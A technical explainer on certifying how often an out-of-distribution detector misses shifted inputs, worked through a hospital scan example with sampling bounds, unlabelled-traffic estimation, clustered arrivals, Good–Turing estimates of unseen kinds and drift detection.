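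Each new function also uses up some of the failure probability. The variant allots δ/(2k²) to the kth function, which keeps the total below δ for any number of functions. For the hospital, the original detector gets 2.5% and its first replacement gets 0.625%. With the exact check, the original needs 72 clean shifted scans instead of 59. The replacement would need 99 if people still read every scan, but they now read only a fifth of the scans that the old detector passes. If both detectors tend to miss the same scans, the replacement needs up to 485 labelled shifted scans, which would take almost 17 months.

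The experiments did not use the safe variant. They set thresholds from all the shifted inputs so far, including those used for training, and put each new function into service immediately. At first, they retrained after every 100 new shifted inputs. With the tuned margin, a function needs about 500 fresh shifted inputs before any threshold qualifies, so at that rate the safe variant would have trained about five replacements before the first was ready.

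Miss rates still stayed below the target while the shifted inputs stayed the same, and Yamada and colleagues leave the reason open. It may be that they retrained only a small network on top of fixed image features and eventually had about 20,000 shifted inputs to train it on. A hospital with a few hundred shifted inputs has much more reason to worry that its detector has memorised them.

### Mistakes in the labels

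Both algorithms assume that the experts' labels are correct. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, warns that an imperfect reference standard can bias the measured accuracy of a test. For the hospital, the effect depends on the direction in which the experts err.

If readers mislabel one normal scan in 1,000 as shifted, they add about one false entry a day, as many as the real ones. Most of these mislabelled scans have normal-looking scores, so they count as misses. In the bell-curve example, the measured miss rate would be about 34% instead of 5%, and the hospital might never get a certificate. A second reader can fix this with little work by checking the one or two scans a day labelled "shifted".

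The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a shifted scan that readers call normal is not counted. If readers overlook half of the shifted scans that the detector misses and recognise all the others, a true miss rate of 9.5% looks like 5%. Readers may well make mistakes on the same scans as the detector, since both pick out scans that look unusual. The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k had fooled human labellers, and detectors missed most of them too. To find such mistakes, someone would have to reread a sample of the 999 scans a day that readers call normal.

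Audited scans also need the same careful reading as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The researchers checked the other 74 against a different standard. A weaker check on negative results makes a test look better than it is. Readers who know that the detector has already passed a scan may look at it less closely, so the hospital should mix audited and flagged scans together and hide the detector's result.

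## Calibrating from unlabelled traffic

Finding 59 shifted scans means reading roughly 59,000 scans, so the hospital would save a lot of work if it could estimate the miss rate from scores alone. The detector already scores every scan, and the hospital can learn how normal scans score from its training population. If normal scans haven't changed since then, any difference between the training scores and the traffic scores must come from shifted scans.

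### Subtracting the normal scores

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Traffic is a mixture of normal and shifted inputs, so at any threshold

traffic pass rate = (1 − γ) × normal pass rate + γ × miss rate

where γ is the shifted share and a pass rate is the share of inputs that score above the threshold. Rearranging gives

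miss rate = (traffic pass rate − (1 − γ) × normal pass rate) / γ

The algorithm measures the two pass rates on a sample of unlabelled traffic and a sample of known normal inputs. It then estimates the miss rate at every threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose estimate is at most some value q.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a sufficient size n for each of the two samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate at the adopted threshold is at most q + ε if

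n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − γ)/γ)²

For small shares, n grows with 1/(ε²γ²). The table uses an ε of 5 percentage points and a δ of 5%.

| Shifted share | Traffic sufficient under Theorem 1 | Time at 1,000 inputs a day | Mean wait for 59 labelled shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 10 months | 590 inputs |
| 1% | 35 million | 95 years | 5,900 inputs |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 9,600 years | 59,000 inputs |

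Even these figures understate the traffic that the subtraction method needs. An ε of 5 points uses up the hospital's entire 5% target, so q would have to be zero. Setting q to 2.5% would leave 2.5 points for ε and require four times as much traffic.

### Why the noise is divided by the share

The proof uses a result by Pascal Massart that limits how far a measured pass rate can differ from the true one at any threshold. The formula divides by γ, so it multiplies an error in the traffic pass rate by 1/γ and an error in the normal pass rate by (1 − γ)/γ. To estimate the miss rate to within 5 points at a share of 0.1%, the hospital must know both pass rates to within 0.0025 points. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the required sample size grows as 1/γ².

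The same thing happens with a simple count of the scans that pass. In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, the threshold that misses 5% of shifted scans passes 64% of normal ones. Among 59,000 scans, about 37,800 normal scans would pass, with a standard deviation of 117, along with three shifted ones. If the detector missed 20% of shifted scans instead of 5%, the total would rise by nine, too few to notice against that variation. Having a reader label the scans removes the variation, because the normal scans no longer enter the count.

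The 1/γ² in the arrival bound of Vishwakarma and colleagues came from a loose proof, but here the number of scans needed does grow as 1/γ². Even if the hospital knew the normal pass rate exactly and wanted a one-sided 95% margin of 5 points at a single threshold chosen in advance, it would need about 250 million scans, or 680 years of traffic. A better detector needs fewer, because almost all normal scans pass at its threshold and the count varies less. With the shifted curve centred on 0, about 10 million scans would be enough, which is still 27 years of traffic.

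### What happened in simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with nine measurements per input. In shifted inputs, three or four of the nine had a higher average. They set a target miss rate of 5% and gave the algorithm the true share of shifted inputs. The table shows the average miss rate over 100 runs, by the size of each sample.

| Shifted share | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
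|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.0% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 17.4% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The misses at small shares are partly systematic, because the algorithm adopts the lowest threshold whose estimate qualifies and so favours thresholds whose estimates are too low by chance. The estimates can even be negative. Some runs were also much worse than the average. At a 1% share with 10,000 inputs, the results imply that about one run in 20 missed more than 15%.

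One fix is to force the estimated miss rate to fall as the threshold rises, as the true rate must. For the same share and sample size, this cut the average miss rate to 1.9%, but the detector flagged half of all normal inputs, whereas the ideal threshold would have flagged 1.4%.

Theorem 1 is loose. At the 1% share, it requires 9.3 million inputs to guarantee what 95 of the 100 runs achieved with 10,000. One reason is that the theorem covers the noisiest part of the score range, where half of normal inputs pass, and this detector's ideal threshold was far from there. But even the smallest share simulated was ten times the hospital's.

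### The share has to come from somewhere

The subtraction formula contains γ, the share of shifted inputs, which the hospital doesn't know. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on γ is enough, as long as the detector would flag at least as large a fraction of shifted inputs as of normal ones at every threshold. The surgical-instrument classifier that was more confident on unfamiliar robotic tools than on real graspers fails this condition. When the condition holds, overestimating γ makes the threshold stricter, so the miss rate stays within the guarantee but false alarms increase.

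In tests on six standard data sets with shares of 10% to 40%, overestimating the share by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. The hospital's share is much smaller, so the same absolute error would do more damage. The next table shows the effect in the bell-curve example, assuming unlimited data.

| Share the hospital assumes | True miss rate | Normal scans flagged |
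|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% (correct) | 5% | 36% |
| 0.11% | 1.3% | 58% |
| 0.2% | under 0.1% | 90% |

So the hospital would need to know the share of shifted scans to within much less than a tenth of its value. By Haldane's calculation, even a standard error of a tenth of the share takes about 100 labelled shifted scans, which is more than the 59 needed to certify a threshold directly.

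A more basic obstacle is that the scores of unlabelled traffic don't determine the share of shifted inputs, as *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) explains. Any traffic that fits a share of 0.1% also fits a share of 0.2% in which the extra shifted inputs have exactly the same scores as normal ones. The threshold that seemed to miss 5% of shifted inputs would then miss 64% of the extra ones, making the true miss rate about 35%. The paper cites a 2010 result by Blanchard and colleagues that, under mild conditions on the normal data, no method can give a useful upper confidence bound on the share without assumptions about the shifted inputs.

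Existing estimators therefore aim for the smallest share of out-of-distribution inputs that fits the traffic. Liu and colleagues compared nine of them at shares of 10%, 20% and 40%, and several came close to the true share with enough data. This is encouraging for uses such as sorting insects in river samples, where a tenth of the specimens might be of an unfamiliar species. But the smallest share that fits is unsuitable for a guarantee, because underestimating the share leads to too high a miss rate.

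### When the normal set is not clean

The subtraction also needs a reference set of normal scans with almost no shifted ones. Last year's unread archive would contain about the same 0.1% of shifted scans as the new traffic. If the hospital used it as the reference set, the two pass rates would be equal, and the formula would return the traffic pass rate as the miss rate. To bring that estimated miss rate down to 5%, the hospital would have to flag 95% of all scans.

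Setting a false-alarm rate is much less sensitive to such contamination. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies conformal calibration when the set-aside sample contains a few shifted inputs. If these mostly look suspicious, they make the cut-off less strict, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than the limit allows and catches fewer shifted inputs. For the hospital, five shifted scans in a sample of 5,000 would lower a 5% false-alarm rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

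The loss is substantial with more contamination and a stricter limit. Bashari and colleagues used photographs, with a 1% false-alarm limit and a reference set in which 5% of the images were shifted. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.4%, and a clean set would have let the detector catch almost twice as many shifted inputs. Discarding the most suspicious 5% of the set without checking them raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, because many of the discarded images were unusual but not shifted. When people labelled the 50 most suspicious images and removed only the shifted ones, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% and the detector regained about four-fifths of the detections lost to contamination.

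Fifty labels help a lot here because the large sample of mostly normal inputs, which is the hard part to get, is already available. The labels don't measure how many shifted inputs the detector misses.

### Drift or contamination

The analysis so far assumes that normal scans stay the same. In practice they drift, for example when a scanner gets a software update, and the subtraction would count that drift as shifted inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves that it is not always possible to distinguish drift in normal scans from shifted inputs using unlabelled scores, and works out the consequences.

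Take a detector with a false-alarm target of 10%, and call the most suspicious-looking tenth of the original normal scores the tail. Now suppose the tail comes to hold 14.5% of traffic. There are two possible explanations:

- Normal inputs have drifted, and more of them now score in the tail. There are no shifted inputs at all.
- Normal inputs are unchanged, but 5% of traffic is now shifted and scores exactly like the tail.

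The traffic looks the same either way. If the first explanation is true, the detector may flag only 10% of traffic, so it must let the less suspicious part of the tail through. It flags 10/14.5 of the tail, or 69%. If the second is true, the same threshold catches 69% of the shifted inputs, although someone with labels could have caught them all without exceeding the false-alarm target. In general, a method that keeps false alarms within the target under the first explanation can catch at most

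α / (π + α(1 − π))

of shifted inputs under the second. In this formula α is the false-alarm target, not the target miss rate, and π is the shifted share.

At the hospital's share of 0.1% and a false-alarm target of 5%, the cap is 98%, which still permits a 5% miss rate. The cap falls below 95% once the share exceeds about 0.28%. However, a method may not reach the cap, which covers only shifted scans that look suspicious. The earlier problem of shifted scans that score like normal ones is worse for the hospital and exists at any share.

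Labelling a few inputs from the tail quickly shows whether the traffic has drifted. In the 69% example, about a third of the tail is shifted under the second explanation and none of it under the first, so if the second were right, reading eight inputs from the tail would almost certainly turn up a shifted one. The hospital would need to read about 150 scans from its tail, which is three days' worth.

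### A correction for false alarms

Balachandran also offers a method, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), that resets the threshold from unlabelled traffic while normal inputs drift. It first computes an upper estimate of the shifted share from how few traffic inputs look thoroughly normal by the old standard. Then it chooses a threshold that flags at most

false-alarm target × (1 − upper estimate of the share)

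of all traffic, less a margin for sampling error.

In the worst case, every flagged input is normal. The normal share of traffic is at least 1 minus the upper estimate of the shifted share, so even then the detector flags no more than the target fraction of normal inputs. This limit holds whatever the shifted inputs look like, provided the upper estimate is at least as high as the true share. Guaranteeing that takes either a maximum share set by policy or an assumption about how shifted inputs score, which nobody can check without labels.

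Balachandran tested CDC on 96 combinations of models and data sets covering images, text and documents, with a false-alarm target of 10%. Thresholds set from the training data gave an average false-alarm rate of 19.4%, because the normal test data differed from the training data. In all 1,695 test cases where this drift mattered and at most 10% of inputs were shifted, CDC kept the false-alarm rate below 10%, averaging 4.2%. The median catch rate was 67% of what the same detector achieved with its threshold set on correctly labelled normal data.

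This limits false alarms, but it does not control the miss rate. Suppose the hospital used CDC with a month of traffic, a false-alarm target of 5% and a 5% failure probability for the sampling margins. It would flag about 4% of scans. In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, the detector would then miss about 40% of shifted scans, eight times the hospital's target, and CDC could not detect this. Label-free monitors, such as the one in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), are instead meant to warn that a model's predictions have got worse.

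### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

Some detectors also use unlabelled traffic to update their scores. One type adds a fixed fraction of each batch, the most suspicious inputs, to a store of presumed shifted examples. It then scores new inputs as more suspicious the more they resemble the stored examples.

The trouble starts when a batch contains few or no shifted inputs. The detector still adds its fixed fraction, so normal inputs go into the store. Other normal inputs that resemble them then look more suspicious and are more likely to follow. Balachandran calls this self-poisoning, and models it with the share ρ of the store that is really normal. The chance that the next addition is wrong is close to a straight line:

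q(ρ) = a + bρ

If b is below 1, the store settles where ρ equals q(ρ), which is at a/(1 − b). If that value is 1 or more, the store fills completely with normal inputs. Across 4.3 million additions, the fitted values were about 0.048 for a and 0.947 for b, so the store would settle at about 91% normal inputs.

When shifted inputs are rare, however, feedback causes few of the wrong additions. At a share of 1%, a was 0.94 and b only 0.03, so 94% of additions would be wrong even if the store contained no mistakes. Likewise, if the hospital's detector stores the most suspicious 10% of scans and only 0.1% of all scans are shifted, at least 99% of the stored scans will be normal.

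In the same 96 combinations, Balachandran compared the AUROC of each self-updating detector with that of a frozen copy. AUROC is the probability that a random shifted input looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. When shifted inputs arrived in clusters and made up at most 10% of traffic, AUROC fell by 0.163 on average, and the store was more than 90% normal. In a repeat with new random seeds, AUROC fell by 0.114. When shifted inputs made up 1% of traffic, all 96 combinations got worse, by up to 0.41. Adding fewer inputs per batch reduced the damage but didn't remove it. The poisoned detectors also flagged almost nothing, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the detectors were working well.

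Balachandran's remedy is to judge every addition to the store against a fixed set of normal inputs rather than against the store itself. In the main experiments, this kept normal inputs to at most 11.1% of the store. However, using the store to flag inputs left the median catch rate unchanged.

Controlling the protected detector's false-alarm rate also does not limit how many shifted inputs it misses. In a stress test, Balachandran moved each shifted input three-quarters of the way towards its nearest normal neighbour, as measured by the model's features. The catch rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while the false-alarm rate improved from 5.8% to 4.5%.

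## When shifted inputs come in bursts and in many kinds

So far, we have treated every shifted scan as a separate draw from one population. Suppose instead that a faulty scanner produces 59 scans with streaks before an engineer repairs it, and the detector flags all 59. By the single-check calculation, the hospital can now certify the detector, but the result is good evidence only that the detector catches this kind of streak and almost no evidence about anything else.

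The same problem affects road tests of automated vehicles. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, say it is clearly incorrect to assume that vehicles in a fleet encounter unusual events independently. A blizzard, a leap second or an evening of Halloween costumes affects many vehicles at once.

### Counting bursts instead of scans

Survey statisticians handle clustered data with the design effect. Suppose shifted scans arrive in bursts of m, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes (caught or missed) of two scans from the same burst. If ρ is 0, the scans are as good as independent, and if ρ is 1, the detector catches or misses each burst as a whole. Every scan shares information with the m − 1 others in its burst, which multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by

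design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective count is the number of independent scans that would measure the miss rate equally well. It equals the number of scans divided by the design effect. The table gives the effective count for 59 shifted scans.

| Scans per burst | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 27 | 12 |
| 10 | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| 59 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Ignoring the bursts makes it much more likely that a detector will be wrongly certified. Suppose 60 scans arrive in six bursts of ten, and the detector catches or misses each burst as a whole. If it misses 5% of bursts, it has a 74% chance (0.95^6) of catching all 60 scans. If it missed 5% of scans independently, the chance would be under 5%.

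With bursts of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the hospital would need about 218 scans to match 59 independent ones. This figure is only a guide for a clean-run test, because the formula describes the variance of an average, and the chance of seeing no misses also depends on how the misses group together. Depending on the grouping, the hospital could need anywhere from 70 to 230 scans at the same correlation, so the formula's estimate is close to the worst case.

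The bigger difficulty is that the hospital doesn't know ρ. A clean run has no misses, so it can't show whether misses cluster. Assuming the worst and counting each burst once is safer. If bursts are of similar size and the miss rate is 5%, at most 95% of bursts can be free of misses, whatever the correlation, so 59 clean bursts are enough for a certificate. If shifted scans still average one a day but come in tens, a burst arrives every ten days on average. The mean wait is then 590 days instead of 59, and the 95% limit is 722 days.

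The hospital can group scans by scanner, referring clinic and week. Grouping too broadly only lengthens the wait. Bursts of very uneven size are harder to handle, because the count of clean bursts bounds the share of events the detector misses but not the share of scans. If one event in 50 is a burst of 100 scans and the others are single scans, a detector that misses only the large bursts misses 2% of events and 67% of shifted scans.

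### A rare kind that the detector always misses

Even when shifted inputs arrive independently, a detector with a low average miss rate can miss every input of one kind. Suppose 2% of shifted scans show a particular implant, and the detector labels all of these as normal but catches 97% of the other shifted scans. Its overall miss rate is 4.9%, so a certificate at 5% would be correct, yet it misses all of the roughly seven patients a year who have the implant. The test could easily fail to reveal this, since 59 shifted scans have a 30% chance of including no implant.

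A certified limit on the overall miss rate also limits the miss rate for common kinds of shift. If a kind makes up a share w of shifted scans, its misses contribute w times its own miss rate to the overall rate. Its miss rate can therefore be no higher than the overall limit divided by w.

| Clean run of shifted scans | Limit on overall miss rate | Limit for a kind with a 20% share | Limit for a kind with a 2% share |
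|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 25% | none |
| 299 | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

To certify the implant scans directly, the hospital needs 59 of them. They arrive once every 50 days, fifty times more slowly than shifted scans as a whole, so the mean wait is 2,950 days, or about eight years. A run of 2,995 shifted scans of all kinds with no misses takes about as long and is more useful, because it certifies every kind with a share of at least 2% without sorting the scans into kinds or correcting for the number of kinds.

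But the pooled run needs a threshold strict enough to avoid any miss in eight years. If the detector misses 2% of shifted scans, it will miss about 60 in that time, and the hospital will have to examine each kind separately. Dividing a total failure probability of 5% equally among 50 equally common kinds allows 0.1% for each, which raises the number of scans required per kind from 59 to 135. Collecting that many would take 18 years for an average kind and about 22 for the slowest.

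A lower detection target is more realistic for rare kinds. If the detector catches five implant scans out of five, that is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least half of all such scans. Five implant scans take 250 days to arrive on average.

### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

The hospital can test the detector separately on a kind of shifted input only after that kind has appeared. *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020), a post by Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, retells how a test car had trouble with kangaroos in Australia. The software assumed that an animal's feet were on the ground when it estimated the animal's distance. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the fault.

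Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next input is of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The estimate is simply

(number of inputs whose kind has appeared exactly once) / (number of inputs)

The reason is that a scan's kind is missing from the rest of the collection exactly when the scan is the only one of its kind. The share of such scans therefore shows how often a scan is new relative to all the others. Suppose the hospital sorts its first 59 shifted scans as follows.

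| Times the kind has appeared | Number of kinds | Number of scans |
|---|---|---|
| once | 6 | 6 |
| twice | 3 | 6 |
| three times | 2 | 6 |
| 5, 7, 11 and 18 times | 4 | 41 |
| total | 15 | 59 |

The next shifted scan has an estimated 6/59 chance, or about 10%, of belonging to a kind the hospital has never seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. At one shifted scan a day, a new kind should turn up about every ten days.

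A certificate at 5% remains valid even when the missing mass is 10%. Every kind was new when its first scan arrived, and a random sample contains new kinds at the rate at which they occur. If the detector missed all unseen kinds, a clean run of 59 would have been very unlikely. The missing mass matters when the hospital tests kinds from a list. If the hospital certified each of the 15 known kinds at 5% and knew nothing about the others, the detector's overall miss rate could be as high as 14.7%.

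The estimate itself is imprecise at this sample size. On average it is too high by at most 1/n, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains in an appendix. The same appendix gives a bound that holds for any population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

of the true missing mass. For 59 scans and a 5% failure probability, that is 68 percentage points, which tells the hospital nothing. Bringing it down to 5 points would take about 10,300 shifted scans, or 28 years. The typical error is much smaller, at most about √(s + 2d)/n, where s is the number of kinds that have appeared once and d the number that have appeared twice. For the table, this is 5.9 points, so anything from almost zero to a little over 20% is plausible.

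Bursts bias the estimate of unseen kinds downward, which is the dangerous direction. If a new kind arrives as five scans from one faulty machine, it isn't counted among the kinds seen only once. The hospital should record those five scans as a single event here too.

### What counts as a kind

The answer also depends on how finely the hospital divides its scans. If it treats all implants as one kind, few kinds will have appeared only once. If it separates them by manufacturer, body part and scanner, nearly every kind will have appeared only once, and the estimated missing mass will approach 100%.

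Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used this type of reasoning to estimate how much of a system's future input has too little support in its data. In recordings from motion sensors on two people, they first defined a situation by activity alone, which gave 14 situations. Adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The share of data in thinly supported situations rose with each refinement, although the recordings were the same. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and about 95% had a code that occurred fewer than five times.

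Pal and colleagues present their measure as an extension of Good–Turing estimation, but they computed these results from the observed frequencies. That method gives unseen situations a probability of zero, so the 95% describes only codes that were rare in the sample, not codes that had yet to appear. Their movement data also came from five-second windows that started every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data and the counts look better supported than they are.

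*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses distance between inputs instead of named kinds. An input counts as "seen once" if no other input lies within a chosen radius. The hospital could then work from the network's internal features, but someone would still have to choose the radius, which determines how fine the kinds are. A sensible radius would group scans on which the detector tends to succeed or fail together.

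### Whether surprises ever run out

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues with a numerical example that testing may never find most of the surprises that matter. In the example, two automated vehicles each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and both are tested for a billion miles.

- The first vehicle faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. Every kind appears about ten times during the test, so engineers have a good chance of fixing them all.
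- The second faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The test reveals about 1% of them. After engineers fix every one, the vehicle still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

The second vehicle's surprises have a heavy tail. Each kind of surprise is too rare to worry about alone, but together they cause nearly all the trouble. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, apply the argument to a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data. A kind of event that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from those data. Many such kinds will be absent, and some will occur soon after launch.

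The remaining risk can still be measured. Good–Turing estimation distinguishes Koopman's two vehicles long before the end of the test. After 100 million miles, each has met about 100 surprises. About 37% of the first vehicle's surprises are the only one of their kind so far, compared with almost all of the second's. The engineers would therefore know that fixing surprises one at a time would help the first vehicle and not the second.

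Heavy tails make the estimate more reliable in relative terms, because many kinds will have appeared only once however much data is collected. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian proved in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) that under such tails the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches 1 as data accumulate. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), no other estimator converges faster when the tail follows a power law.

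Ben-Hamou and colleagues also show how to forecast new kinds. Dividing the number of kinds that have appeared once by the number of all kinds so far gives an estimate a of how heavy the tail is. Doubling the sample should then add

(2^a − 1)/a × (number of kinds that have appeared once)

new kinds. In the hospital's table a is 6/15, or 0.4, so the next 59 shifted scans should bring about five new kinds. In this model the missing mass shrinks in proportion to n^(a − 1). Reducing it from 10% to 1% would take about 2,700 shifted scans, or seven and a half years. If a were 0.8, merely halving it would require 32 times as many scans as the hospital has now.

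The stronger reply to Koopman, at least for a detector, is that nobody needs to see every kind of surprise. His arithmetic assumes that each fix deals with one kind, but a detector can flag a kind it has never met. An interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) made a similar point about people, who can reason through an unfamiliar traffic situation after six hours of driving lessons. Random sampling can test whether a particular detector manages this. If the second vehicle's detector flags 59 independent surprises in a row, the 5% certificate is as good as it would be for the first vehicle, even though nearly every future surprise will be new. This assumes, as Liu and colleagues do, that future shifted inputs come from one stable population, which may contain any number of kinds.

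Koopman has moved closer to this position. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* still treats the supply of unusual situations as practically infinite, but says the question is whether people can accept the risk from those that developers don't catch, not whether developers can catch them all. Robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff to help vehicles through situations they can't handle. For that to work, a vehicle has to recognise when it needs help, which is the ability a detector's miss rate measures. Koopman calls this recognition a huge technical challenge because models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

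Part of the heavy-tail argument still holds, because a miss rate counts every shifted input equally even though some misses do more harm than others. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which a sample of a million tickets is unlikely to contain. If one shifted scan in 1,000 shows something that kills within hours, there is a 94% chance that none of the hospital's 59 shifted scans does. In that case, the certificate would not show whether the detector catches the scans that matter most. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of shifted input by its consequences, but this helps only with kinds that someone can name in advance.

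### Extrapolating from the tail

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to events too rare to appear in a test. A developer might try 1,000 prompts on a language model before launch and see no harmful answer, while users will send billions. The tested prompts differ in their probability of producing a harmful answer, and the paper uses these probabilities, which provide information even if no harmful answer appears.

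Their method converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher:

ln(share of prompts scoring above s) = as + b

The slope a is negative. Extending the line to a share of 1/n predicts the score of the most dangerous prompt among n. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, justifies a straight line for a broad class of distributions whose maximum follows the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores come from a distribution in this class.

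The method was tested on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

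The most relevant test for a detector was forecasting the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a fixed level, because a miss rate is the same sort of quantity. The typical error was a factor of about seven with 100 prompts and six with 1,000. The bell-curve method was wrong by a factor of at least 2,000.

With 100 shifted scans, the hospital could fit such a line to the ten highest scores and estimate the threshold needed for a miss rate of 0.1%. Certifying that rate would take 2,995 clean scans. If the error were as large as in those experiments, the true miss rate at the estimated threshold might be 0.7%. The estimate is useful for comparing detectors or planning a larger deployment, but it does not certify the miss rate. Jones and colleagues give no confidence limits for their forecasts and list them as future work.

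Unlike the exact check, the forecast depends on the shape of the tail. If the shifted scores follow a bell curve, the true tail falls faster than the line, so the forecast overestimates the miss rate. The forecast can also underestimate the miss rate when a rare kind of shifted scan looks almost normal and none has arrived yet, because the scores of those scans cluster far above the ten highest that the line is based on. The exact check needs at least 59 shifted scans without a miss to certify a 5% miss rate, partly because it has to allow for such a cluster.

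The hospital must still wait for shifted scans to use this method, because before launch it has no sample of them to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues could generate 100,000 prompts in advance, and they assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. They also checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

Extrapolation is more useful once scans have begun to arrive, because it uses near misses. The exact check counts a shifted scan that scores just below the threshold as a catch, just like one far below it. With the fitted line, a score just below the threshold is also a sign that misses are close. Koopman and Wagner likewise want developers of automated vehicles to track near misses, which are usually much more common than accidents. If several shifted scans score just under the threshold, the hospital has reason to raise it before the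 first miss.

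## When the shifted inputs change

A certificate covers only the population of shifted scans that the hospital sampled. In the bell-curve example, shifted scores centre on 2, and with a threshold of 3.64 the detector misses 5% of shifted scans. If a new clinic then starts sending shifted scans that look more normal, and the centre rises to 2.8, the detector misses 20% at the same threshold and the certificate is out of date.

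A change in the share of shifted inputs, or in the normal scans, would not have this effect. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a change in normal inputs by moving the centre of their simulated normal scores from 5.5 to 5, with a standard deviation of 4, while keeping shifted scores centred on −5. Their algorithm kept misses under control without adjustment. The change only raised false alarms at the best threshold from 16% to 20% of normal inputs.

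With a cautious threshold, the certificate can remain correct after a small change in the shifted scans. When the hospital set its threshold at the highest of 59 shifted scores, the median true miss rate was 1.2%. That rate would rise to about 4% if the centre moved to 2.5, and the certificate would still be correct. It would rise to about 7% if the centre moved to 2.8.

### A window of recent labels

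The algorithm of Vishwakarma and colleagues normally estimates the miss rate from every shifted input labelled since launch. After a change, the old labels outnumber the new ones for a long time and hold the estimate down. For this situation, Vishwakarma and colleagues propose a window: the system calculates both the estimate and the safety margin ψ from only the latest N labelled shifted inputs. It signals a change when

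estimated miss rate at the threshold in use − ψ > α

The operator can then either let new inputs gradually replace old ones in the window or restart. Restarting empties the window and sends every input to people again.

Taken literally, this signal can hardly ever fire, because the system recalculates its threshold after every label and adopts only thresholds at which the estimate plus ψ is at most α. To trigger the signal, the estimate would have to jump by twice the margin, or about three percentage points. If the window holds 5,000 inputs and people audit a fifth of the passed ones, one more label moves the estimate by at most 0.1 points. The detections in the experiments must therefore have come from some other comparison, perhaps with a threshold that stayed in place longer. A hospital that wants to use the signal should keep one threshold fixed for the test, even if it adjusts the working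 threshold.

The margin also limits which changes the signal can detect. With 5,000 inputs in the window, the tuned margin is about 1.5 points, so a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 6% would usually go undetected.

### What the change experiments found

Vishwakarma and colleagues changed the shifted inputs halfway through streams of 100,000 inputs, a fifth of which were shifted. In the simulated streams, the centre of the shifted inputs' scores moved from −6 to −5. This change is mild, since a threshold that missed 5% of the old shifted inputs would miss 8% of the new ones, and the safety margin made the thresholds in use stricter than that.

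The windowed versions adapted faster than the version without a window, and smaller windows adapted fastest. The size of the tuned margin suggests that, on average, the true miss rate should return to 5% about 7,000 inputs after the change with a window of 5,000 shifted inputs, and after about 25,000 with a window of 10,000. Without a window it should take about 130,000 inputs, but only 50,000 remained.

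The margin stops shrinking once the window is full, so with small windows the system stayed further from the best threshold and flagged more normal inputs. When nothing changed, a window of 5,000 still kept misses under control, but results varied more between runs.

In a separate test, the system restarted as soon as it detected the change. Misses fell to zero at once because people were checking every input, and the system then recovered gradually. The version with a 5,000-input window detected the change early but never got close to the best threshold, while the version without a window detected it late. Vishwakarma and colleagues judged a window of 10,000 inputs a good compromise.

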